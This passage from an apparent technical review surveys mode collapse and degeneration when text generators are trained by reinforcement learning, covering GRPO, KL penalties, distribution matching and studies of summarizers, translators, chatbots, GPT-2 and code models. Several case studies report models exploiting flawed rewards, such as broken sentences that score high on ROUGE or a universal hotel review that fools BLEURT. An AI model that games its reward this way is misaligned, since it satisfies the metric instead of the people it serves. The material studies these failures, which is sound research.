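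This helps reconcile the translation results. The drop from 2.9 to 2.85 under a constant reward has to come from second-order effects, which grow with the square of the step size. The simulations by Choshen and colleagues used a large learning rate of 0.1. With smaller steps, noise matters less for the same amount of learning. Wang and colleagues argue that second-order effects are negligible in practice because learning rates for language models are around one in a million. But that figure applies to the network's parameters, and a small change to each of billions of parameters can move a logit much further, so we can't tell from the learning rate alone how much noise contributes in real training.

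Their experiments support the first-order rule. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rewarded responses, entropy fell if they updated only on the tokens that the single-token rule associates with a decrease, and rose if they updated only on the others. The effects reversed for penalized responses. They also criticize the covariance theory for relying on the advantages of tokens that the policy never sampled, which most algorithms can't easily estimate.

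Both theories are about a single choice, usually of the next token. Lochab and colleagues point out that a model can stay uncertain about individual tokens while its complete solutions converge on a few strategies.

### Removing the advantage of frequent outputs

If likelier outputs gain because the gradient multiplies each advantage by p_i, one remedy is to cancel that factor. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The logit of outcome i then moves at

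r_i − p_i · R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. In the three-output example R is 2, so the logits of A, B and C move at 0.4, 0.6 and −1.0. The less likely correct output now rises faster, and training settles at 50% for each. More generally, with nonnegative rewards, each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. The scaled average reward equals R for every policy, so this method works by changing the update and not by making some policies score higher than others.

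In one demonstration, an agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarded outcomes, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the agent reached both early in training, but nearly all its samples ended up at the outcome with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. With inverse-probability scaling, it kept reaching both at similar rates. The researchers also trained Gemma-3 4B, a language model, on problems with many valid answers, while keeping a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the scaling raised the share of valid answers the model could produce from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. The causal graph result was the best of 15 combinations of settings, but even the worst, at 18%, was better than ordinary GRPO.

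The method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples, so it needs outcomes that recur. If it counted complete texts and all of them were different, every reward would grow by the same factor and the correction would disappear. The method therefore counts answers or structures instead, so texts that lead to the same answer can still collapse into one. According to the paper, the method doesn't directly apply to algorithms that learn a separate estimate of future reward, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

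The scaling also doesn't replace the prior. With the rewards from the earlier sentiment example, it would give "great great great great" about 36% of the probability, because it doesn't account for how little probability the pretrained model assigns to that text. It prevents training from collapsing onto one outcome, but a separate KL penalty is needed to keep the text fluent.

Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the policy toward a uniform distribution over only the correct responses. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once in 64 attempts from 68.4% with ordinary GRPO to 73.2%. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed, at 33.9% against 34.1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also solved more problems in 64 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy fell from 41.8% to 39.7%. These results are consistent with drift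 among correct solutions reducing the number of problems GRPO can solve in 64 attempts, though the penalty could also have helped by improving exploration.

A third proposal limits how much reinforcement a single kind of output can receive. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex and Einhorn consider a policy that earns 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". PPO compares each reward with an estimate of the average reward. In their example, that estimate drops after every "party", so the next "wedding" again earns more than the estimate, and its logit grows without limit. They replace the average with the predicted reward of the chosen word, so reinforcement stops once the prediction is accurate. With one logit per output, this adds each output's reward to its initial logit. Outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio of probabilities, which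 gives the conditioned distribution at β = 1.

In the comments, a reader objects that the fluctuating estimate comes from the learning rate and isn't the cause of collapse. The exact gradient supports this objection, since it favours the likelier of two equally good outputs even when V is exactly right. The proposal also gave less clear results outside the simple example, when Einhorn trained a small transformer to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. PPO quickly learned the best strategy. The modified method kept a mixture, but its results were inconsistent and it may have been drifting toward random play.

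## What happened when text generators were trained on a metric alone?

Starting in 2015, researchers used reinforcement learning to train small networks that translated sentences, summarized articles or captioned images, with an automatic metric as the reward. Each network had first learned to imitate human examples of its task, and this imitation-trained version is the pretrained model in these studies. Training on the metric alone often raised the score but made the text worse. In most cases the metric had a visible flaw, so the studies support the claim that a prior protects against a bad reward more strongly than the claim that models collapse under a good one.

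### Why researchers optimized metrics directly

BLEU, the n-gram score for translations, measures how much of the output also appears in a human reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the output. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the output is "the cat sat", all of the output's words are in the reference, but they cover only half of it. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

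*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave two reasons for training on BLEU and ROUGE. The first was exposure bias, which arises because a model trained by imitation is always given the correct previous words during training but continues from its own words in use, so its mistakes accumulate. The second was that imitation training scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the whole text. These metrics aren't differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can't optimize them, but REINFORCE can because it only needs a score for each sampled text.

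The researchers never got REINFORCE to converge from random weights. With about 10,000 possible words at each position, a random policy almost never writes anything that earns a useful reward. So they started from the pretrained model and introduced the reward gradually. At first, REINFORCE trained only the last two or three words of each text and imitation trained the rest. They then moved the boundary back until REINFORCE trained the whole text. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions.

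But improving one metric could worsen another. Training the headline-writing model on ROUGE lowered its BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80, while training it on BLEU raised that score to 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues collected no human ratings and didn't measure diversity, so we can't tell from their study whether the text became less fluent or less varied.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained translation models on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. They kept the imitation objective with a small weight of 0.017, so this was not pure reward maximization. For English to French, reward training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters gave the translations an average of 4.46 out of 6 before reward training and 4.44 after it.

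The team offered three possible explanations: the raters saw only 500 sentences, the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people value in a translation. They then left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger data. These results show no loss of fluency, and the study didn't test diversity. But the results raise doubts about whether small gains in BLEU mean anything. Choshen and colleagues reinforced those doubts three years later, when they obtained a small gain using a constant reward.

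### Summaries with higher scores and broken sentences

The clearest early case of lost fluency is in news summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a network to imitate human summaries of about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network sampled one summary and produced another by always choosing the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the other summary's, and less probable if its score was lower.

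The researchers compared three models. The first was trained only to imitate human summaries, by minimizing the likelihood loss (the summaries' negative log-probability). The second continued training on reward alone, and the third on a mixture of reward and likelihood loss. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

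| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. The most common fault in its summaries was a run of short, cut-off sentences toward the end. The published example summarizes an article about Jenson Button, a racing driver who missed the start of a race. It opens with two good sentences copied almost word for word from the article, but later breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and ends with the single words "In" and "And". It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article.

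The human reference has a full sentence containing the words "Lewis Hamilton has", so the fragment earns credit for three matching words even though it stops there. A bad metric caused this loss of fluency. The study contains no evidence about diversity, because the researchers generated one summary per article. They also blocked their models from using any three-word sequence twice in the same summary, which would have hidden a tendency to get stuck in loops.

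### The likelihood loss as a stand-in for a prior

Adding the likelihood loss back restored readability. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that ROUGE measures overlap with a reference, that a language model measures readability better, and that the likelihood loss trains a language model. In the mixed objective, they weighted the reward at 0.9984 and the likelihood loss at 0.0016. Because the two losses have different scales, these weights don't show how much each one influenced training.

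The mixed objective has a similar effect to a prior, even though it doesn't contain the pretrained model π0. Imitation training produced π0 by minimizing the objective's imitation loss on the same human summaries. Continuing to minimize that loss during reward training pulls the policy toward the distribution that π0 approximates.

The likelihood loss pulls on the policy differently from a KL penalty because it is an average over human texts, while the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own texts. Suppose the pretrained model matches human writing and the policy starts out identical to it. The policy then moves 5% of its probability, taken proportionally from all other texts, to a garbled text that the pretrained model would write one time in a billion. The likelihood loss rises by −log 0.95, or about 0.05, however strange the garbled text is. The KL divergence rises by about 0.84,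 and would rise further if the text were less probable under the pretrained model. The likelihood loss therefore heavily penalizes a policy that stops producing ordinary texts, but it penalizes occasional nonsense less than the KL penalty does.

Keeping the likelihood loss in the objective doesn't always keep summaries readable. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) kept it while training a stronger summarizer on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14, a larger drop than Paulus and colleagues saw without any likelihood loss. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they got longer.

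Scialom and colleagues then changed the reward to a combination of ROUGE-L and two scores for how well a question-answering program could answer questions about the article from the summary alone. They weighted the three scores to fit human ratings of earlier summaries. With this reward, readability was 6.96, close to where it had started, and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21. Both runs mixed in the likelihood loss, so the metric probably explains most of the difference between them. In a separate comparison, ROUGE-L scores had barely tracked readability, with a rank correlation of 0.13.

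Image captioners also learned to produce unfinished endings. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained captioners on CIDEr, which compares a caption's n-grams with those of several human captions. One reward-trained captioner ended 46.4% of its captions with fragments such as "with a" or "on a", as in "a tall building with a clock tower with a". Cutting off these endings lowered its CIDEr score from 101.8 to 96.1, so the fragments had been raising its reward.

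The researchers added a very simple prior that let the captioner choose, at each step, only words that completed a four-word sequence found at least five times in human captions. This reduced the choice from more than 9,000 words to an average of 56 and eliminated the bad endings. In 1,000 comparisons with a reward-only captioner of the same design, people preferred the restricted captioner's caption 400 times, preferred the other caption 251 times, and rated the two equal 349 times.

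This is another case of lost fluency and a bad metric. The reward-only captioner may also have lost some diversity, because 59% of its captions were new, meaning absent from the training data, compared with 78% for the restricted captioner. But novelty is only an indirect measure of diversity, since a captioner that wrote the same new sentence for every image would score 100%.

### Captions and translations that lost variety

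*Describing like humans* (2019) gives more direct evidence on diversity. The study trained captioners on mixtures of the likelihood loss and the CIDEr reward and sampled ten captions for each image. Giving the reward more weight made the captions more accurate but less diverse, even though the likelihood loss was still present.

A much more extreme collapse happened in translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems on several metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. They trained each system to maximize the expected score over 12 candidate translations of each sentence, with no likelihood term.

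On a test set of 3,003 English sentences, the system trained on BLEURT produced the same German hotel review 689 times, and a version that differed only in one capital letter 386 times, whatever the English sentence was about. Together these made up more than a third of its output. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, and includes the malformed word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine.

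Pure reward maximization should lead to one fixed text per prompt, but here the system produced the same text for many prompts because the metric scored it highly against almost any reference. Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the system's translation training data and suggest that this made such sentences easy to produce. That would also fit the policy gradient's tendency to favour outputs that are already likely.

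Training on another neural metric, BARTScore, produced a German-to-English translation system whose most frequent outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!". Both this output and the hotel review depended on a flaw in the metric, but the system that produced the hotel review mainly lost diversity, while this one also lost fluency.

For English to German, training on BLEURT or BARTScore reduced BLEU to zero. The same kind of training on two other neural metrics did far less damage, with COMET reducing BLEU by about 15% and BERTScore raising it slightly. The missing prior was therefore not enough to cause a visible collapse in runs of this length. The researchers proposed adding the likelihood loss or combining several metrics, and reported that these changes made training more robust and improved the translations.

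Even a metric based on word overlap can be a useful reward. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU to train much larger pretrained models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to follow instructions. On four benchmarks, these models performed about as well as models whose reward came from a learned model of human preference.

### Melodies and molecules

The studies described so far restrained the policy with human examples or a list of permitted word sequences. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead used the pretrained model, which they called a prior. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the network on rewards for following rules from a book on composition, such as staying in key, starting on the key's home note, and not repeating a note too often.

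Three versions of the training used the frozen copy. One added the log-prior term to the reward, and the other two used a full KL penalty. A fourth used only the music-theory reward. All four started from the same pretrained weights.

The average log-probability of the reward-only version's notes under the original model fell to −3.65. The average would have been about the same if the original model had treated all 38 actions available at each step as equally likely, since the logarithm of 1/38 is −3.64. All three versions with the prior stayed above this level through 3 million training steps.

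The reward-only version wasn't necessarily choosing notes at random, although Jaques and colleagues describe it as essentially random relative to the original model. Random notes would normally average well below −3.64, because at most steps the original model gives many of the 38 actions very low probabilities, which pull down an average of logarithms. A melody could also follow every rule and still have a low average if the rules favour notes that are rare in real songs. The result shows that the network lost much of what it had learned from the songs, but the average doesn't measure how the melodies sounded or how much they varied.

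In a listening test with 192 ratings, people clearly preferred melodies from all three versions that used the prior over those from the original model. This supports combining the reward with the prior. But the test left out the reward-only version, so it doesn't show whether listeners would have disliked melodies made without the prior.

The prior also had faults. In the original model's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to passages that repeated a note excessively, and reward training with the prior reduced this to almost zero. The version that stayed closest to the original model was less popular with listeners than the other two. That version's melodies still included runs of repeated notes, which the researchers attribute to the original model's strong tendency to repeat notes.

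In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write molecules as strings of letters, with rewards for chemical validity, ease of manufacture and resemblance to drugs. They noticed that it could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", or by writing long chains of carbon, "CCCCC…", which scored unrealistically high on one of the chemical measures. They corrected the reward by penalizing strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data.

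These outputs look like lost diversity and degeneration, but the researchers don't say whether the network that produced them had the prior. The episode is therefore evidence of a bad metric, not of what happens without the prior. Even the final version, which used the prior, wrote simpler molecules with more carbon than the original model did. The original model already gave carbon a high probability, so staying close to it did little to discourage such molecules.

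### Chatbots with and without the KL penalty

Two years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) reported human ratings of chatbots trained with and without a KL penalty. The chatbots learned from 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. The reward combined several signs of a good conversation, including positive sentiment in the user's next message, the number of words the user typed, and how often the user wrote "ha". It also gave the bot half a point for using a question word and another half for a question mark.

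The chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. Its replies included "where did you say to me?" and strings of half-finished phrases. The chatbots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Divergence from the pretrained model rose quickly and kept rising throughout training without the penalty, and stayed lower with it.

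In a follow-up with a larger set of conversations, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) also asked people to rate the original model. Both studies used 7-point scales. The penalized models in the table used the same basic learning method as the reward-only ones, Q-learning.

| Study | Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
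| 2019 | Reward only | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| 2019 | With KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
| 2020 | Original | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| 2020 | Reward only | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 |
| 2020 | With KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.88 | 2.65 |

The evidence consistently shows a loss of diversity. In 2020, reward-only training reduced the diversity rating from 4.05 almost to the bottom of the scale, and the penalty recovered about half of the loss. Results on fluency are mixed. The penalized chatbot was more fluent than the reward-only one in 2019, but the two were about equal in 2020, and both were less fluent than the original. The 2019 study is also a case of a bad metric, because its points for asking questions were easy to exploit.

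The training method also complicates the results, because these chatbots learned from a fixed set of past conversations and couldn't try out new replies. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each possible word, and it tends to overestimate the reward of words that rarely or never appear in the data. Without a chance to test these estimates, the chatbot drifts toward replies that are rare or absent in the data. The KL penalty counteracts this error as well as flaws in the reward, so we can't assume that the reward-only chatbots show what happens when training finds the true maximum of expected reward.

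In the 2019 study, using the pretrained model only to suggest words didn't keep the replies fluent. One model sampled candidate words from the pretrained model and chose the one with the highest estimated future reward. People rated it 3.13 for diversity but 1.87 for fluency, the lowest fluency score of any model in the study. Jaques and colleagues explain that the reward estimates were unrealistic for ordinary language, so the choices were close to random.

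People didn't rate the penalized chatbots higher than the original model. In 2019, the penalized chatbots drew more positive reactions from users but had no better quality ratings, and in 2020 their overall ratings were lower. They also repeated themselves more than the original did. Jaques and colleagues suggest that training on so little data had narrowed the chatbots to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

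## What happened when a pretrained model was trained to show one simple property?

Training on reward alone made GPT-2 write broken, repetitive text even when its only task was to include a certain word or express a certain sentiment. This is harder to explain than the failures with ROUGE or BLEURT, because those metrics sometimes score bad text above good text. Here the reward was a yes-or-no test that a huge number of fluent texts pass, so a model could earn the maximum reward and still write fluent, varied text. Khalifa and colleagues, who ran these experiments, also tested a method that trains the model to match a target distribution of texts instead of maximizing reward. This kept the text readable and varied, but some samples failed the test.

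### Seventeen tests that ordinary text can pass

All 17 experiments started from the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The policies wrote passages of 25 or 40 tokens without a prompt. Nine experiments rewarded a single word: "US", "China", "Canada", "amazing", "Paris", "restaurant", "amusing", "Vampire" or "Wikileaks". Four rewarded any word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four used classifiers for positive, very positive and very negative sentiment and for clickbait.

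GPT-2 already produced texts with the desired property, though some properties were rare. When the researchers drew a million samples from it, 4,600 contained "amazing". About 7 in every 1,000 samples mentioned "US", but only about 1 in every 12,500 mentioned "Wikileaks". A policy learning to write about Wikileaks therefore produces few successes early in training.

### How distribution matching works

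The target is again the pretrained distribution restricted to texts that pass, π0(x)·b(x)/Z, where b(x) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and Z is the share of the pretrained model's samples that pass. The target's divergence from the pretrained model is −log Z, the lowest possible for a policy that always passes. This divergence is about 5.0 for "US" and 9.4 for "Wikileaks".

Filtering GPT-2's samples would give exact draws from the target, but a single text about Wikileaks would take about 12,500 attempts. Khalifa and colleagues instead trained a policy to approximate the target:

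1. Make two copies of the pretrained model. One is the policy π, and the other is a sampler q that writes the training texts.
2. Draw texts from q and give each one the weight π0(x)·b(x)/q(x). Texts that fail get a weight of zero.
3. Raise the policy's log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
4. Estimate whether π is now closer to the target than q is. If so, replace q with a copy of π, and repeat from step 2.

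At first the sampler matches the pretrained model, so every passing text has a weight of 1. Suppose the sampler later writes one of these texts ten times as often as the pretrained model did. The text's weight is then 0.1, so ten appearances count as much as one did before. On average, training pushes each passing text in proportion to its pretrained probability, however often the sampler writes it.

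REINFORCE has no such correction, so a text that becomes ten times as frequent has ten times the effect on the update. Both methods make the same first update on average, because the policy, sampler and pretrained model are still identical, but their updates differ once the policy changes.

In a separate test on the words "Vampire", "Paris" and "US", training was much slower when the sampler stayed fixed than when it was updated, especially for the rarer words. A fixed copy of GPT-2 rarely writes "Vampire", while an updated sampler writes it more and more often.

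The weights can also make training noisy. Korbak's thesis reduces the noise by subtracting a baseline, an idea from reinforcement learning. The average weight is a natural baseline because, if the policy and the sampler both match the target exactly, every text has the weight Z, and subtracting Z leaves nothing to reinforce. The thesis also extends the method to models that receive prompts, with experiments on translation, summarization and code. Each prompt has its own target and Z, so the weights need to be scaled separately for each prompt.

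### Four methods compared

Khalifa and colleagues compared distribution matching with three kinds of reward training. The first, plain REINFORCE, maximized the pass rate. The second used REINFORCE with the target's unnormalized score, π0(x)·b(x), as the reward. The third maximized the pass rate minus a KL penalty, following Ziegler and colleagues (2019).

During training, the researchers repeatedly sampled 2,048 texts from each policy and measured pass rate, divergence and diversity. On average across the 17 experiments, reward-only training reached its highest pass rate very early and moved very far from GPT-2. Its texts repeated words (low Distinct-1) and overlapped heavily with one another (very high Self-BLEU). Using the target's score as the reward gave the highest Self-BLEU. The KL-penalized policies passed slightly more often than the distribution-matched ones, but they were less diverse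 and much less stable during training. Distribution matching improved the pass rate smoothly, stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity scores overall.

The study has no human ratings of these policies, so the evidence on fluency comes mainly from published samples. For each method and test, the researchers printed eight randomly chosen texts and counted how often each occurred among 10,000 samples.

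| Training | "Very positive" samples | "Paris" samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Broken phrases, each written once | "Paris" over and over, with one string written 99 times |
| Target's score as reward | One sentence, written 10,000 times | Five versions of one sentence, written 7,065 times in total |
| Reward with KL penalty | Mostly two sentences, written 4,418 and 3,560 times | Fluent sentences, each written once |
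| Distribution matching | Fluent sentences, each written once | Fluent sentences, each written once |

### Why did reward-only training break the sentences?

The reward-only policy for very positive text produced strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". The policy rewarded for mentioning Paris produced a word or two and then repeated "Paris" until the text ended. The repetition didn't affect the reward, because a text that mentions Paris once earns as much as one that mentions it twenty times.

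The training process probably explains the difference. When the policy samples a passing text, REINFORCE raises the probability of every token in it, including the rewarded word. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes "Paris" more likely in one place tends to make it more likely elsewhere. The reward doesn't penalize the extra mentions, but the KL penalty would penalize them heavily, since GPT-2 gives a long run of the same word very little probability.

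The damage varied from test to test. One string consisting almost entirely of "Vampire" made up 1,576 of 10,000 samples. The policy trained on very negative sentiment wrote complete but monotonous sentences, such as "It's just awful" followed by close variants. The "kitchen" policy mostly wrote about programming and used the word "can" constantly, presumably because the word list includes it as a kind of container. Even a simple test can reward something other than what its name suggests, but that mismatch doesn't explain the "Paris" samples, which had exactly the property the test was meant to reward.

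### Why did the target's score produce one sentence?

The score π0(x)·b(x) equals the pretrained probability for texts that pass and zero for texts that fail. Maximizing it therefore favours the most probable passing text, even though the target spreads its probability over many. The published samples show this in nearly every experiment. In 12 of the 17, the policy wrote exactly the same text in all 10,000 samples. For "Paris", "amazing" and "US", it wrote close variants of one text. For "Wikileaks" and "amusing", none of the printed samples contained the word.

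Most of the repeated texts were of a kind found on many web pages. The policies for "China" and "Canada" settled on the same menu of countries, which includes both names. Those for "kitchen" and "computers" settled on the same form for entering an email address, and both positive-sentiment policies thanked readers for supporting local journalism. These texts are readable, or at least recognizable as parts of a web page, so the pretrained probability in the reward prevented strings like "Paris Paris Paris", but it did not make the outputs diverse.

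### Why did the penalized policies repeat themselves?

Khalifa and colleagues report that the KL-penalized policies also lost diversity in 5 of the 17 experiments. The printed samples show repeated texts for "kitchen", "computers", clickbait and both kinds of positive sentiment. In each case, the target's score had selected at least one of the repeated texts. The two most common sentences from the penalized policy for very positive text appeared in about 80% of its samples.

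The penalized objective doesn't require this repetition. With a yes-or-no reward, the conditioned distribution keeps all passing texts in their original proportions, and no printed sample from the matched policies in these five experiments appeared more than once. The repetition therefore looks like a failure to reach the optimum. It also fits the policy gradient's tendency to favour outputs that are already likely. The penalty works against that tendency, but repeating a common piece of web text adds less divergence than repeating an unusual sentence.

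The penalty coefficient β started at 0.2, and the method adjusted it to keep the divergence near a target of 6. If β had stayed at 0.2, the best possible policy would have mentioned Paris in only about 7% of texts and Wikileaks in about 1%. All eight printed "Paris" samples contain the word, which suggests that β fell a long way during that run. None of the eight "Wikileaks" samples mentions Wikileaks. A divergence of 6 would have allowed a pass rate of about 70% on "Wikileaks", so the target alone can't explain this result. The penalized runs used batches of 256 texts, and at GPT-2's original rate a mention of Wikileaks would turn up about once in 49 batches, so the policy may have had too few successes to learn from.

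### The cost of matching

Distribution matching didn't reach a 100% pass rate, though its average was still rising when training stopped. Of its 32 printed samples for the four classifiers, 19 passed. All 32 reward-only samples passed. The researchers point out that perfect compliance is trivial if quality and diversity don't matter, because a policy can write the same passing sentence every time.

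To test whether the algorithm was at fault, they then took the 4,600 GPT-2 samples containing "amazing", set aside 500, and trained GPT-2 to imitate the rest. This is ordinary supervised training on exact samples from the target, with no reward or sampler. The model predicted the 500 unseen texts best when about 56% of its own samples contained the word. Further training raised that share, but by then the model was memorizing its training examples. GPT-2 thus had trouble learning the rule without losing generality even with ideal data, although more examples might have helped.

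The method had similar trouble with goals about proportions, which can't be made the only optimum by a reward that scores each text separately. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Training it toward a target of 50% raised this to 36.7%. When the target also required every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

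Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, showed how to close most of this gap after training. They drew texts from the matched policy and accepted or rejected each one at random, with a lower chance of acceptance for texts the policy wrote too often relative to the target. The target for the biographies gave texts about non-scientists a very low but nonzero probability, so a few were still accepted. A stricter setting brings the accepted texts closer to the target but rejects more texts.

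| Scientist biographies | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 100% | 50% |
| Matched policy, all samples | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| About 1 in 10 samples accepted | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| About 1 in 1,000 samples accepted | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Accepting one sample in ten takes a lot of computation, but far less than filtering the original model, which wrote about female scientists in only 0.14% of its biographies. The results also show that a model can comply almost perfectly and still write varied text. Eikema and colleagues achieved that compliance by moving closer to the target, whereas the reward-only policies moved away from it.

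### Code that compiles

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) applied the same methods to code in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*. They trained a model of GPT-2's size on 713,000 short Python functions from GitHub. The reward was 1 if Python accepted a function's syntax and 0 if it didn't, without running the code. The pretrained model already passed 56% of the time, so rare successes can't explain the results. A policy could have reached 100% with a divergence from the pretrained model of only about 0.58.

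Reward-only training quickly raised the pass rate by a large margin, but the policy moved far from both the pretrained model and the target. Most of its functions were one line long, and their logical structure was much simpler than before. Shorter functions have fewer places for errors. If each line had a 10% chance of a syntax error, a one-line function would compile 90% of the time and a ten-line function about 35% of the time. The policy can therefore easily earn more reward by writing less, even though a correct long function earns as much as a correct short one.

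This case looks different from "Paris Paris Paris". The one-line functions were often valid code, so the policy had kept the basic rules of the language, but its output had become shorter, simpler and less varied. Distinct-1 and Self-BLEU scores didn't reflect this and even seemed to improve, because short texts have less room for repetition and overlap. However, token frequencies across 1,000 samples showed a large fall in variety.

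With the target's score as the reward, the pass rate didn't improve at first, then rose quickly to 100% as the policy concentrated on a single function, which was shorter and simpler than average. Distribution matching raised the pass rate steadily while preserving diversity, and its functions became only slightly shorter and simpler. The target requires some shortening because long functions are less likely to compile. The matched policy also became slightly better at predicting unseen human code and broke fewer Python style rules per character. Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning to write valid syntax helped it fit real code better than the pretrained model had. They didn't test a KL-penalized policy, so the study doesn't show whether the penalty would have done as well.

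### The double-dissociation argument

Korbak, Perez and Buckley used results of this kind in their 2022 paper on the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty to argue that maximizing reward makes the text degenerate unless training also minimizes divergence from a target distribution, while minimizing that divergence works even without maximizing reward. On this view, training with a KL penalty succeeds because it approximates a good distribution, and reinforcement learning is only one way to do that.

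The penalized objective fits this description because it can be rewritten as

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

where π* is the conditioned distribution and Z is its normalizing constant. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence from π*. Korbak's thesis concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, with its usual KL penalty, is a special case of distribution matching. The reverse isn't true, since distribution matching can also aim at targets such as a 50% share of biographies about women.

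The experiments strongly support the first half of the argument. Reward-only training did serious damage on both English and code, even though the rewards were simple and many good texts could earn them. The policies collapsed even in the runs that used the target's score, where the reward contained the pretrained model's probabilities. Including the prior in a reward is therefore not enough to prevent collapse if the objective is still to maximize that reward.

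The second half also has good support, although one could object that the matched policies passed the test less often and stayed fluent only because they had barely moved from GPT-2. The rejection experiments largely answer this objection, since the accepted biographies were almost all about scientists and remained close to the target. They show that the target is a good one, but they reached it by discarding samples. The supervised test with "amazing" suggests that a small network may not reach it by training alone.

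The KL-penalized policies are harder to fit into the argument, because in theory they were minimizing divergence, yet they lost diversity in five experiments. One possible reason is that the two methods measure divergence in opposite directions. Distribution matching minimizes KL(p‖π), where p is the target and π is the policy. This is large when the policy gives too little probability to texts that are likely under the target. The penalized objective minimizes KL(π‖π*), which penalizes such omissions less. But the methods also used different training algorithms, and matching used batches of 2,048 texts, eight times as many as the penalized runs. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

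The argument also leaves open how much of the benefit comes from aiming at a distribution and how much comes from building that distribution out of the pretrained model. In these experiments, every policy trained to match a distribution had a target built from the pretrained model, π0. A target that gave equal probability to every string containing "Paris" would also be a very diverse distribution, but nearly all of those strings would be gibberish.

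## Is it the pretrained model that keeps the output readable?

Almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, including almost every string that mentions Paris. The reward usually contains little information about which strings are fluent. A common explanation for why models trained with the KL penalty stay readable is that the pretrained model supplies that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the model in the penalty "encodes fluency". Most of the evidence supports this explanation, but some rewards also contain information about fluency.

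### How rare is fluent text?

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁴ possible strings of 24 tokens, or about e^260. To estimate how many of these look like ordinary text, suppose the model has a perplexity of 20, as if it had 20 equally likely choices for each token. That gives about 20²⁴ typical texts, or e^72. Ordinary text would then make up about one string in e^188, or roughly one in 10^82.

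The perplexity of 20 is illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At a perplexity of 50 there would be about e^94 typical texts, which is still only one in every e^166 possible strings. The estimate counts the model's typical outputs, which aren't quite the same as fluent text. Some typical samples from GPT-2 are incoherent, and many good sentences are too unusual to count as typical.

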